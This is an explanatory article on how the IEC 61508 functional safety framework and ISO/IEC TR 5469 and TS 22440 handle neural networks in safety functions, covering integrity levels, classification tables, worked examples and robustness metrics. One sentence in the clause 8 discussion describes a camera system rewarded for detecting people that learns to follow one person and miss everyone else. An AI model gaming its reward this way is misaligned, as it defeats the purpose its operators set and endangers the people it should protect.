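# Functional Safety Standards for AI Systems: How Verification and Robustness Metrics Enter the ISO/IEC Documents

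## What functional safety requires and why learned components are hard to fit

Functional safety is the part of the overall safety of a machine, vehicle or plant that depends on its protective systems working correctly. Such systems include the emergency stop on a press, railway signalling, and the system that shuts down a chemical plant in an emergency. Many industries build them to IEC 61508, a seven-part standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), or to a sector standard derived from it.

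IEC 61508 assumes that people write down what a protective system must do and then write the program that does it. This assumption does not hold for a *learned component*, a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. An example is a neural network that recognises people in camera images and triggers a robot to stop. The IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) address this problem in two joint documents, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 and its three-part successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

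### Hazards, risk and safety functions

*Functional safety and IEC 61508* (IEC, 2004) explains the basic ideas with a machine that has a rotating blade under a hinged cover. An operator has to lift the cover to clean the blade. Lifting it trips a switch that cuts power to the motor and applies a brake, so the blade stops when someone comes near it.

IEC 61508 has a term for each part of this example. The machine is the *equipment under control*. The blade is a *hazard*, meaning a potential source of harm, and a hand reaching the blade while it still turns is a *hazardous event*. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity, so it depends on how often somebody lifts the cover and on whether the blade would bruise a hand or cut it off. The stop is the *safety function*, which brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to a specific hazardous event. The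 Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an identical national edition of TR 5469, shows that the report uses these definitions unchanged.

Many safety measures fall outside functional safety. IEC's guide counts a sensor that switches off a motor before it overheats as functional safety, but not heat-resistant insulation on the same motor. The insulation protects against the same hazard but doesn't have to react to anything. Good practice is to eliminate the hazard through design first, then add guards and protective devices, then give users information. Functional safety covers the second step.

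The stop function on the blade machine must meet two requirements. The first, from a hazard analysis, is that once the cover is 5 mm open, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. The second, from a risk assessment, is how certain it must be that the stop works, which IEC's guide puts at level 2 on a scale of four. Both requirements apply to the whole chain of switch, circuit, contactors, motor and brake, so a machine with a perfect switch but a worn brake fails them.

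### Random and systematic failures

The chain can break in two ways. One is a *random hardware failure*, such as a relay contact welding shut after years of use. Nobody can predict when a given relay will do this, but a large population of relays fails at a fairly steady rate that engineers can measure.

Alternatively, somebody may have typed 50 mm into the controller where the design called for 5 mm. Every copy of the machine then has the same fault, and each one fails whenever an operator lifts the cover by 20 mm and reaches in. Replacing the controller doesn't fix the fault. IEC 61508 calls this a *systematic failure*, meaning one with a fixed cause in design or process that can be removed only by changing that design or process. The ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work on occupational safety, attributes such failures to specification and design errors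 that appear with particular combinations of inputs, certain environmental conditions, or wrong data from a sensor or operator.

When engineers built safety functions only from hardware, functional safety dealt mostly with random failures. According to TR 5469, software shifted the focus to systematic failures because it does not wear out. If a program fails, the fault was already there when it was delivered. The same is true of a trained neural network whose parameters stay fixed. The chip that runs the network can fail at random, but if the network misses a person in a clear image while the chip is working correctly, the failure is systematic.

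### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL), from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements* notes that railway signalling often has to meet SIL 4. Each level has a target range for dangerous failures, expressed as an average probability of failure per demand for functions that lie idle until a rare emergency, and as a rate per hour for functions that act often or continuously.

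| Level | Dangerous failures per demand (average probability) | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Each range includes its lower bound but not its upper bound. If operators lift the blade machine's cover many times a day, the hourly column applies, and SIL 2 means less than one dangerous failure per million hours (about 114 years) of continuous running.

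The per-demand figure takes a little more work. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, define it as an average over the time τ between two regular tests of the function:

PFDavg = (1/τ) · ∫ PFD(t) dt, with t running from 0 to τ

Here PFD(t) is the probability that the function has failed, undetected, by time t. For a part that fails at a constant low rate λ, PFD(t) is roughly λt, and its average over a test interval τ is about λτ/2. A relay with one dangerous failure per million hours, tested once a year (8,760 hours), has an average of about 0.0044, which is in the range for SIL 2. Testing the same relay every month lowers the average to about 0.00037, in the range for SIL 3, because maintenance staff find failures sooner.

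No such method works for the mistyped 50 mm. Its failure rate depends entirely on how often operators lift the cover by the wrong amount, and a replacement part would have the same fault. *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity*, from Omron, includes IEC's explanation that a developer can generally demonstrate the numerical targets only for random hardware failures. Assessors have to judge the measures against systematic failure qualitatively.

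To meet a safety integrity level (SIL), a design must reach the failure target, include a minimum of hardware redundancy, and have enough *systematic capability*, a grade for how carefully each element was designed. For software, IEC 61508-3 lists the techniques that count towards this grade and requires more rigour at higher levels. These techniques include coding standards, static analysis (examining code without running it), tests that exercise every branch of the program, formal proof, and traceability (a documented link from each requirement to the design that implements it and the tests that check it).

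So no measurement is enough by itself to establish a SIL. If software ran for a million hours without a dangerous failure, its developer would still have to explain to the assessor how the team built it. Software also has no SIL of its own. According to IEC's explanation, reproduced by Omron, "SIL 2 software" is shorthand for software whose developers used techniques good enough for a particular safety function at SIL 2.

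### Verification and validation

This process involves verification and validation throughout. *Verification* means checking that the output of a development step meets the requirements for that step, for example that the code that reads the switch matches its design. *Validation* means checking that the finished system meets its safety requirements in its intended use. For the blade machine, somebody lifts the cover 5 mm and measures how long the blade takes to stop.

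Machine learning engineers use "validation" to mean a step inside training, in which they check a developing model on held-back data to decide, among other things, when to stop. A safety assessor would not call a developer's "validation accuracy" validation, and TR 5469 warns readers about the two meanings. A model that has converged, meaning that further training no longer improves it much, is ready for testing, but convergence does not guarantee quality.

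### Why learned components fit badly

Suppose the factory replaces the blade machine's cover with a camera and a neural network trained to stop the blade when a person comes near. The hazard, the risk and the required SIL stay much the same, but the evidence for meeting that SIL changes. The network's failures are systematic, so its developers have to rely on the techniques in IEC 61508-3, most of which depend on a written specification and readable code. Clause 9.2 of TR 5469 covers the problems that result.

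Learned components are hard to fit first because their requirements are hard to specify. Anyone can check a requirement such as "5 mm open" with a ruler, but nobody has written an equivalent for "a person is near the blade" in terms of pixels, which is largely why a neural network is used. In practice, the specification is replaced by the choice of training images and the loss function, the formula that scores the network's errors during training. The requirements are implicit in thousands of examples, so an assessor cannot trace a given behaviour back to a statement that calls for it. Nor can an assessor tell from the documents if none of the images shows a person in a dark coat.

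Even when developers of a neural network know about a hazard, they cannot address it in isolation. In ordinary safety software, engineers assign each hazard one or more protective measures and design these not to interfere with one another, so they can test each measure separately. A neural network handles all hazards with one shared set of parameters. If it fails to detect gloved hands, the developers can add pictures of gloved hands and retrain it, but this may also change how it responds to bare hands in poor light. Test results from before the change are then weak evidence of how the retrained network behaves.

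Software engineers normally design some tests from the description of the problem and others from the structure of the program. Because the structures of the problem and the program roughly correspond, good coverage of the program is some evidence of good coverage of the problem. IEC 61508-3 relies on this correspondence when it sets targets of 100% for statement or branch coverage. A typical image-recognition network, however, runs the same multiplications and additions for every picture, so a single photograph can achieve full or nearly full statement coverage without testing how the network handles dark coats. TR 5469 adds that outputs often look unpredictable even when the algorithm is deterministic, which further weakens tests based on internal structure.

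Finally, operating conditions change after testing. When the factory changes its lighting or workers wear thicker clothes in winter, the images become less like those in the training set. The right answer can change too, for instance when a new layout makes a different distance count as "near". Developers can retrain the model, but updating safety software takes significant work and requires a new assessment. A component that keeps learning in service makes the problem worse, because its behaviour gradually diverges from what was tested.

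Annex A of TR 5469 goes through the software techniques in IEC 61508-3 table by table, and some apply to AI better than others. Stress tests, fault trees and black-box tests (which look only at inputs and outputs) still apply. Coding standards apply to the software libraries underneath a network, but the annex calls them "very difficult" to apply to the model itself. Formal proof is possible to some degree, but hardly possible for a whole AI application. Limits on complexity need a new definition because neural networks typically have no branching statements to count, and the annex suggests counting nodes, connections or layers instead.

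The annex is more favorable to learned components than clause 9.2. For example, it marks traceability as applicable, whereas clause 9.2 describes the lack of individual statements to trace. The two are compatible if traceability stops at the data. A developer can link the requirement "detect gloved hands" to a set of images and a set of tests, but not to anything identifiable inside the network. This is much weaker than traceability for ordinary code. The annex also gives no SIL ratings for its techniques, so a developer who applies all of them still does not know which level they would support.

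### The documents and the committees behind them

TR 5469 leaves such questions open partly because of the kind of document it is. ISO and IEC publish several kinds, and they differ in force:

- An *International Standard* sets out agreed rules, guidelines or characteristics. Under the current procedures of ISO/IEC (2026), it needs the votes of two-thirds of the participating national bodies, with no more than a quarter of all votes against.
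- A *Technical Specification* (TS) covers a subject still under development, or one on which members could not agree a full standard. It can contain requirements, and it also needs a two-thirds majority of the participating members that vote.
- A *Publicly Available Specification* (PAS) answers an urgent market need. It can contain requirements too, but it lasts six years at most, after which ISO converts or withdraws it. ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, is an example.
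- A *Technical Report* (TR) informs. It can describe the state of the art or collect experimental results, and it sets no requirements.

None of these documents is law. Companies follow them because a contract, a customer or a regulator asks them to. A manufacturer can claim conformity with a standard or a specification, but not with a report, because a report sets no requirements. TR 5469 can therefore only describe the difficulties of using a camera on a blade machine.

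Two committees share the work on functional safety and AI systems. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which ISO dates to 2017, handles artificial intelligence, and IEC TC 65/SC 65A is responsible for IEC 61508. The Bureau of Indian Standards lists their joint working group as JWG 4. Egawa and Mariani (2022) report in *Functional Safety and AI technologies* that the work on TR 5469 also ran in liaison with the team that maintains the software part of IEC 61508.

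The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and TR 5469 notes that mature functional safety standards either do not cover AI or, in some cases, forbid it. IEC (2026) lists the third edition of the general part as still in development, with voting closed on 13 November 2026. Its draft scope, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1*, sorts AI technologies as TR 5469 does, by how far known methods can handle them. Under this draft, IEC 61508 applies on its own where existing methods suffice, but only in combination with the extra requirements of TS 22440 where developers need additional methods, as with many neural networks.

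## How ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor TS 22440 are built

TR 5469 covers three uses of AI around a safety function. Engineers can build the safety function itself with AI, as with the camera and network that stop the blade. They can let AI control a machine and guard that machine with a safety function that contains no AI. Or they can use AI as a tool when developing a safety function, for instance to write part of its code. In the text published by the Bureau of Indian Standards, all three fall under the second step of risk reduction, guards and protective devices. The report offers no method for AI that helps remove a hazard through design or that informs users.

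KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article by a German commission on occupational safety and standards, described the project during drafting as the first to set out principles for developing and scrutinising such functions. TR 5469 as published has the more modest aim of making developers aware of the properties, risk factors, methods and limits of AI so that they can apply it appropriately. Egawa and Mariani expected publication in the summer of 2023, but BSI's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) dates it to 8 January 2024.

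The core of ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a classification in clause 6 and a procedure in clause 7. Clause 8 reviews the properties of AI systems that affect safety, and clauses 9 to 11 survey testing, system design and development processes. Of the four annexes, the most relevant here are Annex A, which covers the techniques of IEC 61508-3, and Annex B, which gives two worked examples.

### Usage levels: what the AI does

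A developer first identifies the AI's role in or around the safety function. TR 5469 classifies this role by *usage level*. The table applies the six levels to the blade machine, with illustrative examples that do not come from TR 5469.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example on the blade machine |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the running safety system, with automated decisions possible | A network detects a person and stops the blade |
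| A2 | Part of the running safety system, without automated decisions | A network monitors the brake and reports wear |
| B1 | Used only in developing a function that can decide automatically | A language model writes code for the controller that stops the blade |
| B2 | Used only in developing a function that cannot decide automatically | A language model writes code for the wear report |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A network schedules cleaning, which changes how often operators lift the cover |
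| D | Outside the safety function and separated so well that it has no effect | A network sorts product photographs on an isolated computer |

AI inside a safety function is at level A, and AI used as a development tool is at level B. AI that controls a machine guarded by non-AI protection is at level C or D, depending on how well engineers have separated the AI from the protection.

The SIL, not the usage level, reflects how much depends on the function. It follows from the hazard and the risk, and TR 5469 states that the required level of safety is the same whether or not developers use AI. A function at level A1 may need SIL 1 or SIL 3. A2 is also not always less serious than A1. If the wear report is the only way anyone would learn that the brake is failing, a wrong report can leave operators with a machine that does not stop. A note in TR 5469 therefore allows the grade of a diagnostic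 function to change with its importance.

Developers can also change the level by changing the design. TR 5469 suggests this for systems whose correct outputs can't be specified in advance, such as those trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a score). If testing can't establish whether such a component is safe, the team can take it out of the safety function, which moves it to level C. On the blade machine, the team could keep the cover switch as the safety function and use the camera only to slow the blade when somebody approaches. If the camera missed someone, that would place one more demand on the switch, which engineers know how to assess.

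### Technology classes: what is known about the AI

The second question is whether known methods can show that the AI has the properties it needs. TR 5469 has three *technology classes*:

- Class I is for AI that developers can build and review with existing functional safety standards.
- Class II is for AI that existing standards cover only in part, but for which developers can identify additional requirements, methods and techniques that reduce the risk enough.
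- Class III is for AI that existing standards do not cover and for which no known methods can establish the required properties.

A single component can contain elements from several classes. The C++ libraries that carry out a neural network's arithmetic are ordinary software, so they can be Class I, while the trained model that runs on them is more likely to be Class II or III because of its parameters. When engineers set the few parameters of a linear function by hand, they can explain and review each one, so the function is Class I. Trained parameters can also be Class I if engineers can analyse and verify them, but engineers usually can't do this for neural networks.

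So the class depends on the state of knowledge as much as on the network. A new verification method could move a network from Class III to Class II without any change to its parameters.

TR 5469 combines the levels and classes in what it calls an example of a classification table. Condensed, it looks like this:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2, C | Existing functional safety standards | An "appropriate set of requirements" | No adequate set of properties and methods known |
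| D | Existing functional safety standards | Existing functional safety standards | Existing functional safety standards |

The table allows components to keep learning in operation only at level D, where they cannot affect the safety function. At levels A1 to C, they must finish learning before they enter service.

Most developers of neural networks will look at the Class II column, which gives them very little guidance. It has the same four words in all five rows, from A1 to C. According to a footnote, the requirements for each level come from existing concepts of risk reduction and the literature reviewed in clauses 8 to 11. The footnote refers to Annex B for examples, but both examples there are at level A1. A team that uses a language model to write safety code (level B1) can't learn from the table or the examples how its obligations differ from those of a team that uses a neural network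 in an emergency stop.

According to the table, no adequate set of methods for Class III was known when the report came out. Clause 10.2.5, however, describes a statistical method for assessing AI systems and ends with the statement that such information is "considered in the justification for Class II and Class III AI technologies". In this method, engineers treat the trained model as a mathematical function with probabilistic behaviour, test it on inputs distributed like those in service, and calculate a confidence interval for its maximum error.

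The two passages are hard to reconcile. If statistics were enough to justify a Class III component, an adequate method would exist and the component would belong in Class II by definition. Perhaps the drafters meant that statistics can be only part of the case for a Class III component, alongside, for instance, a backup that contains no AI. That reading is more sensible, but the report doesn't state it, so a developer could cite clause 10.2.5 in support of a component while an assessor cites the table against it.

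### From properties to acceptance criteria

TR 5469 has a procedure, the *three-stage realization principle*, for AI that existing standards do not fully cover. It divides an AI system into data acquisition, "knowledge induction" (mostly training, but also the use of human knowledge), and the processing of new inputs into outputs. For the blade machine, the first stage is the camera and its images, the second is the training that turns labelled images into parameters, and the third is the network running on each new frame. The stages are not a development life cycle but a way to make developers examine the data as well as the program, because a dirty lens or a wrong label can be as dangerous as a bug.

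Within each stage, developers work through a chain of four steps:

1. They choose the properties that the stage should have.
2. They break each property down into topics.
3. They find methods and techniques that address each topic.
4. They derive acceptance criteria from those methods, possibly with metrics or thresholds.

Suppose the property is robustness to changes in the image, and one topic is whether dirt on the lens affects the decision. The method could be to test the network on artificially smeared images, and the acceptance criterion could be that it still detects the person in a given share of them.

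This does not explain why that share is good enough. In TR 5469, that justification is part of an overall acceptance argument, which developers can present as an *assurance case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument has to show that the chosen criteria agree with general principles of risk acceptance. Two such principles are ALARP, which requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, and GAMAB, a French abbreviation for the rule that a new system must be at least as good overall as what came before.

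The order of the steps is a weakness because the criteria come from the methods. A team that picks methods it finds easy to run will end up with criteria that are easy to meet. This problem can be detected only through the overall argument, and TR 5469 has no rule for deriving a test threshold from a SIL.

The report also does not fix which properties developers have to consider. Clause 8 is a literature review covering six groups: automation and control, transparency and explainability, the environment, hostile inputs, hardware, and the maturity of the technology. Some of its most useful parts are warnings about remedies that are less safe than they sound. Under human supervision, a driver who does not understand why an automated car is going so slowly may take over, unaware that the road is covered in black ice. Rewarding a sweeping camera for detecting people during training can produce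 a system that follows one person around the room and misses everybody else.

Developers then select the properties for their own case, and two reasonable teams can choose differently. The car example in Annex B includes diversity and confidence. The robot example omits both and adds verifiability, although both systems feed camera images to a neural network that can trigger a stop.

### A worked example: the warehouse robot

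In the robot example, a driverless platform carries materials around an industrial warehouse. Its software has two domains. The application domain receives tasks over a wireless link, works out where the robot is, and steers it. The safety domain contains an emergency stop, a protective stop (which halts the robot when something gets too close), a speed limit, and muting (which temporarily suspends a protective function). Only the protective stop uses machine learning. The example assumes that the safety functions are independent of one another and that the application domain is isolated from them.

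For the protective stop, cameras around the robot send images to a neural network, which produces a depth image giving the distance to the surfaces in view. Other software turns the depth image into a three-dimensional view of the scene, checks it for a safety violation and, if it finds one, signals the motor to stop. TR 5469 treats only the network and its depth image as AI, and engineers can validate the rest with existing standards.

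The usage level is easy to determine. The network is part of a running safety system and a stop can follow without any human decision, so the level is A1. The class has to wait, because it depends on whether the developers can find methods for all the properties they need. Annex B lists six properties, each in the form of questions, and assigns them to the three stages:

| Property | Main question | Stages |
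|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | What must the network do, and which training images, and how many, does this take? | Data, training, output |
| Domain shift | What if the warehouse differs from the training environment? | Training, output |
| Verifiability | How can developers assess the network, and how does this relate to standards for safety sensors? | Training, output |
| Robustness | How well does the network cope with input changes from hardware, surroundings, operations or ageing? | Data, output |
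| Interpretability | Can people understand the results, and do these match the safety requirements? | Training, output |
| Transparency | Do people understand the parts of the model and the reasons for its design? | Training |

The last row contains a slip. The annex discusses transparency in its list of properties, but the table that assigns the stages has "explainability" in its place, as do the slides of Egawa and Mariani. Elsewhere TR 5469 distinguishes the two. A system is transparent if the people concerned can get appropriate information about its internal processes, and explainable if it can present the important factors behind a result in a way that humans understand. A developer could provide transparency with design documents, but explainability would need a technique that works on the network's results. The slip does little harm in an informative report, but in a requirement it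 would leave developers unsure what to deliver.

The six properties and three stages make twelve combinations to analyse. Annex B works out one of them, verifiability at the output stage, in four topics:

- To assess the network, developers define what a correct output is for a given input and which range of inputs they will evaluate. They then measure performance for pixels, whole images, sequences and data sets.
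- To connect these measurements with existing sensor standards, they trace the performance requirements in those standards to requirements on the network.
- To check the verification process itself, they look for failures that appear only when several factors coincide, such as poor light together with a reflective floor. They also have the results reviewed independently and qualify the tools.
- To decide when verification is complete, they fix the amount and type of data in advance, along with criteria for stopping.

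The annex then states that the same analysis applies to all the other properties and that the AI is "as such" Class II. One worked combination out of twelve is weak support for that conclusion. The car example also has twelve combinations and works out only one, the specification of data during training. It gives concrete detail on labelling, with two people independently marking the lane boundaries pixel by pixel in every image and a third marking a random tenth of the images again. But under available methods it lists only "manual curation" and "active learning" (letting the model help choose which data people should label next), without indicating how well either has to work.

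The robot example does show how much the choice of output matters. The robot network's task is easier to specify than that of the blade machine's person detector, because engineers can measure a distance and compare it with the depth image. The decision to stop stays in ordinary code. Annex A supports this approach, noting that standards for safety sensors define person detection through measurable quantities, such as a number of pixels that return a value within a given tolerance, and that this works regardless of the underlying technology. The car's designers can't take this approach, because they first have to work out how to specify what a pedestrian looks like in an image.

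This lets the developers define what counts as an error, but it doesn't solve the whole problem. They still have to know which floors, lighting and loads the robot will meet, and a depth network that is accurate almost everywhere can be wrong about a glass door.

### Which techniques of IEC 61508-3 carry over

Annex A has 19 tables, one for each table of techniques in IEC 61508-3. Most of its comments are based on a distinction between elements that do not depend on the use case, such as the C++ libraries, and elements that do, mainly the trained model. Coding standards, strongly typed programming languages and static analysis suit the libraries but are difficult to apply to the model.

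Most of the remaining rows contain little more than a statement that the technique also applies to AI. This is reasonable for configuration management, interface testing or a guaranteed maximum response time, since none of them depends on how the program was produced.

Some techniques carry over from ordinary software but take on a new meaning for AI. Fault detection in ordinary software looks for problems such as corrupted data or an impossible result. For AI, Annex A adds checks on whether the inputs still resemble the training data and whether new kinds of object or behaviour have appeared. Failure analysis has to include how engineers collected and prepared the data. The analysis of proposed changes starts much earlier. Developers can expect to retrain a learned component, so they plan during development which events will trigger a change and how they will respond. Graceful degradation,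 the ability to keep working in a reduced way, can begin when an output becomes less certain.

IEC 61508-3 calls for certified tools, which is hard for AI teams because they typically use off-the-shelf software. Annex A separates the tools used for training from those that produce the program for the finished machine. Its examples are TensorFlow, which developers use to train a model, and TensorRT, which converts the model into the form that runs in service. According to the annex, TensorRT is certified. This gives some assurance that the conversion did not introduce errors, but no assurance that the model was good before it was converted.

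The annex marks only stateless design, in which a program's output depends on its current input and not on what happened earlier, as simply not appropriate for AI. This is puzzling, because a network with fixed parameters that processes one image at a time keeps nothing from the previous image and so fits the description rather well. The annex gives no reason for the rating.

Some other verdicts conflict. Boundary value analysis means testing at the edges of a range, such as opening the cover by 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 mm. One table marks it as applicable to AI without reservation. Another lists it under static analysis, with a warning that adequate coverage of the input space can be hard to achieve. The warning seems right for images, where nobody can say which pictures lie on the edge between "near" and "not near". A developer should therefore read "applicable" in Annex A as permission to try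 a technique, without assuming that it works.

IEC 61508-3 contains very little on AI. Only one technique in these tables mentions it by name, "artificial intelligence – fault correction", which uses AI to correct faults within a software architecture, not to carry out the safety function. The next row, dynamic reconfiguration, can include a robot adjusting its own network weights as it learns. TR 5469 does not interpret the first entry and comments only briefly on the second. It notes that both are under review for future editions of IEC 61508-3.

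### TS 22440: from description to requirements

The proposal to follow TR 5469 with requirements came through the functional safety committee. The reason given in BSI's *PNW TS 65A-1100 ED1* is that existing cross-industry safety standards do not comprehensively cover AI, which makes it difficult for industries to adopt AI. TR 5469 had investigated this problem, and the ISO/PAS 8800 project on road vehicles had already drawn on the report.

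TS 22440 began as a single project covering both requirements and guidance. ISS's *ISO/IEC WD TS 22440*, a catalogue entry from the Serbian standards institute, lists that project as deleted on 6 May 2024. The committee registered three new projects the same day. Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 22440-1* and *ISO/IEC AWI TS 22440-2*, entries in a commercial standards catalogue, show this for the first two. Part 1 now contains the requirements, Part 2 the guidance and Part 3 examples of application.

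All three parts keep the three uses of AI from TR 5469, with one addition. In TR 5469, the third use is the design and development of safety functions. The abstract of *Artificial intelligence - Functional safety and AI systems Part 1*, the project's entry at the German standards institute DIN, adds their verification. An AI tool that generates tests for a safety function or checks its code would therefore be in scope. The proposals also discuss in general terms how security threats can affect safety. They apply to all types of AI unless a passage specifies otherwise, with particular detail on machine learning.

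According to DIN's abstract, Part 1 is for use together with the applicable functional safety standards. A manufacturer would still take the SIL and the hardware requirements from IEC 61508 or a sector standard, and would add Part 1 for the learned component.

Turning TR 5469 into requirements takes more than changing the verbs, because it is often unclear whether a sentence in the report describes common practice, an option or good advice. In the draft that Egawa and Mariani presented in November 2022, for example, engineers "can" design a backup function without AI, while the published report states as fact that the backup "is designed" that way. This ambiguity can remain in a document that only informs, but in a specification each of these sentences has to become a requirement or a recommendation, or be dropped.

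An assessor must also be able to check each requirement. If Part 1 made the stopping criteria for testing the warehouse robot mandatory, for example, an assessor could ask for the dated record in which the developers fixed the amount of test data, and could refuse conformity if they wrote it after seeing the results. The "appropriate set of requirements" for Class II is much harder to make checkable. Part 1 has to specify what those requirements are, preferably with different ones for a network that stops a robot and a tool that helps to write code. Its drafters also have to decide what statistics can do for Class III.

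The public catalogues show how far each part has come:

| Part | Content | Latest public stage |
|---|---|---|
| TS 22440-1 | Requirements | Registered on 6 May 2024, still listed as an approved work item in 2025 |
| TS 22440-2 | Guidance | Registered on 6 May 2024, still listed as an approved work item in 2025 |
| TS 22440-3 | Examples of application | Committee draft, comment period closed on 11 April 2026 |

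The 2025 entries come from *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey of research, standards and regulation. The date for Part 3 comes from ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*. Parts 1 and 2 have probably also reached a committee draft, because the committee is unlikely to have circulated examples much earlier than the requirements they illustrate. The catalogues do not confirm this, and they list none of the three parts as published. After a committee draft, the working group still has to resolve the comments and win the two-thirds vote that a Technical Specification needs.

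### The third edition of IEC 61508

The timing matters because the next edition of IEC 61508 relies on TS 22440 for Class II. The 61508 Association, an industry body for users of the standard, expects the new edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*. This fits the closing date for voting, 13 November 2026, which is the same for the general part as for Genorma's *IEC 61508-2 ED3* (on hardware), *IEC 61508-5 ED3* and *IEC 61508-7 ED3*.

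In TR 5469, the classes are part of an example in an informative report. But the draft scope of this edition's general part, on BSI's site, refers to definitions of the software technology classes in IEC 61508-4, which contains the standard's binding vocabulary. Whether a network counts as Class I or Class II would then determine which requirements its manufacturer has to meet.

The drafts do not make clear whether Class III is in scope. The scope of the general part does not mention it. The draft scope of the software part, also published by BSI, names all three classes in a single item, but the wording is so unclear that Classes II and III could be read as either in or out of scope. Manufacturers whose networks fall into Class III would need to know which, as would the assessors who have to reject them.

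The software part also changes in ways that affect learned components without mentioning them. Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3* lists new requirements on regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change. Developers need to do this whenever they retrain a network. The list also includes a separate annex with guidance on "data driven systems". This may not mean machine learning, because functional safety engineers also use the term for ordinary software that they adapt to a plant using data tables.

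If IEC publishes the third edition in early 2027 and TS 22440-1 takes longer, the route for Class II will refer to an unpublished document. Manufacturers with a neural network in a safety function would then have to meet additional requirements, with only TR 5469 to help them guess what these will be.

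## Which metrics the ISO/IEC documents name and what they leave open

TR 5469 names many ways to measure a trained model, but it sets no minimum score for any of them. Developers who follow its procedure have to choose the numbers in their acceptance criteria themselves.

### Accuracy and what it hides

During training, machine learning engineers commonly monitor accuracy, the share of inputs for which a model gives the right answer. Higher accuracy suggests better quality but is generally not enough to ensure the required safety properties, according to clause 9.3.1.2 in the text published by the Bureau of Indian Standards.

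Suppose the developers of the blade machine test their person detector on 100,000 images, of which 1,000 show somebody near the blade. The network misses the person in 100 of these images and stops the blade 50 times when nobody is there. With 150 errors, its accuracy is 99.85%, but its *recall*, the share of people it detects, is only 90%. A network that never detected anybody would still be 99% accurate.

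Clause 9.3.4 covers this problem in general terms. Any metric reduces many results to one figure, and the lost information can hide a safety issue. The clause therefore recommends using several metrics and looking separately at misclassifications that affect safety.

A metric's reliability also depends on how much data it is based on. If only 20 of the 1,000 people wear dark coats and the network detects all 20, its recall for dark coats is 100%. But at 95% confidence, the true miss rate could still be nearly 14%. TR 5469 gives 95% as an example confidence level but does not require it.

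The clause also calls for measurements in the field, so that developers can intervene if the assumptions behind their safety case stop being true. This is hard for a protective function because the blade machine can log every stop but not the people it fails to detect. To measure recall in service, the factory needs another source of information, such as a second sensor, human review of recorded video, or reports of near misses.

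### Performance indicators without values

Annex B does not define the four levels of performance indicator that it lists for the warehouse robot's depth network, but plausible versions would be:

- *Pixel:* the error in the distance at each point of an image.
- *Image:* whether the distance to the nearest obstacle is right to within a given tolerance.
- *Sequence:* how many images in a row are wrong while the robot approaches an obstacle.
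- *Data set:* the share of all recorded approaches in which the robot would have stopped in time.

A network can score well on one level and badly on another. If it misses a thin pole that fills 0.5% of the image, it can still classify 99.5% of the pixels correctly.

How often a network misses an obstacle throughout a sequence of images depends on why its errors happen, as well as on its image-level score. Suppose the network scores 90% on single images, missing an obstacle in one image out of ten, and the robot has five images in which to react. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing the obstacle in all five is one in 100,000. If they all come from glass doors, the network misses the door in all five images and the robot drives into it.

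The annex lists these indicators in a column headed "Compliance criteria" but gives no values for a developer to meet. Most other entries in the column are documents or records, and an assessor can at least check that these exist.

### Three tiers of techniques for robustness

Clause 9.3.3 d) covers robustness to input changes that developers expect in use. The model's results should stay stable when an input changes but a person would still put it in the same group or scenario. For example, a worker who moves 10 cm to the left is still a person near the blade. The clause does not specify how stable the results must be.

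The clause does suggest ways to make them more stable. Developers can keep test data separate from training data, prefer smaller models (because large ones can be too sensitive), and search for inputs that upset the result. They can also measure robustness directly with a *safe radius*, the size of a region around one input within which the model's decision does not change. The clause calls this "an emerging discipline" and cites one source for it, M. Wu's 2020 Oxford doctoral thesis.

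Annex C.5 sorts such techniques into tiers for low, middle and high requirements, and each tier includes the ones below it. The annex neither defines the three levels nor connects them to SILs. Their meaning is clear only from the *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2022), which is the source of most of Annex C and was published by Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). The guideline grades safety requirements by *AI safety level*. Levels 1 to 4 correspond roughly to SIL 1 to SIL 4, while levels 0, 0.1 and 0.2 subdivide the range below SIL 1.

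| Requirements in Annex C.5 | Techniques in Annex C.5 | What AIST requires for stability | AI safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Regularization, cross-validation, randomized training, trying different model sizes | A record of the techniques used | 0.1 |
| Middle | Adversarial training, smoothing, generating or detecting adversarial examples | Recorded results of tests on slightly altered inputs | 0.2 |
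| High | Evaluating the maximum safe radius, formally checked robust training and smoothing | A formal guarantee of "a certain level of stability" | 1 |
| No tier | None | Left for future work | 2 to 4 |

*Regularization* limits the model during training, for instance by penalising large weights, so that it does not just memorise the training images. In *cross-validation*, developers train several versions on different parts of the data and test each one on the part left out of its training. Both help a model handle new images that resemble the training images, but neither measures how the model responds when an image changes.

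That begins in the middle tier, where developers train or test the network with *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the model give a wrong output. *Smoothing* averages the model's answers over many noisy copies of an input. In the high tier, developers have to show that no bad inputs exist within a given distance of an input; searching for them and finding none is no longer enough.

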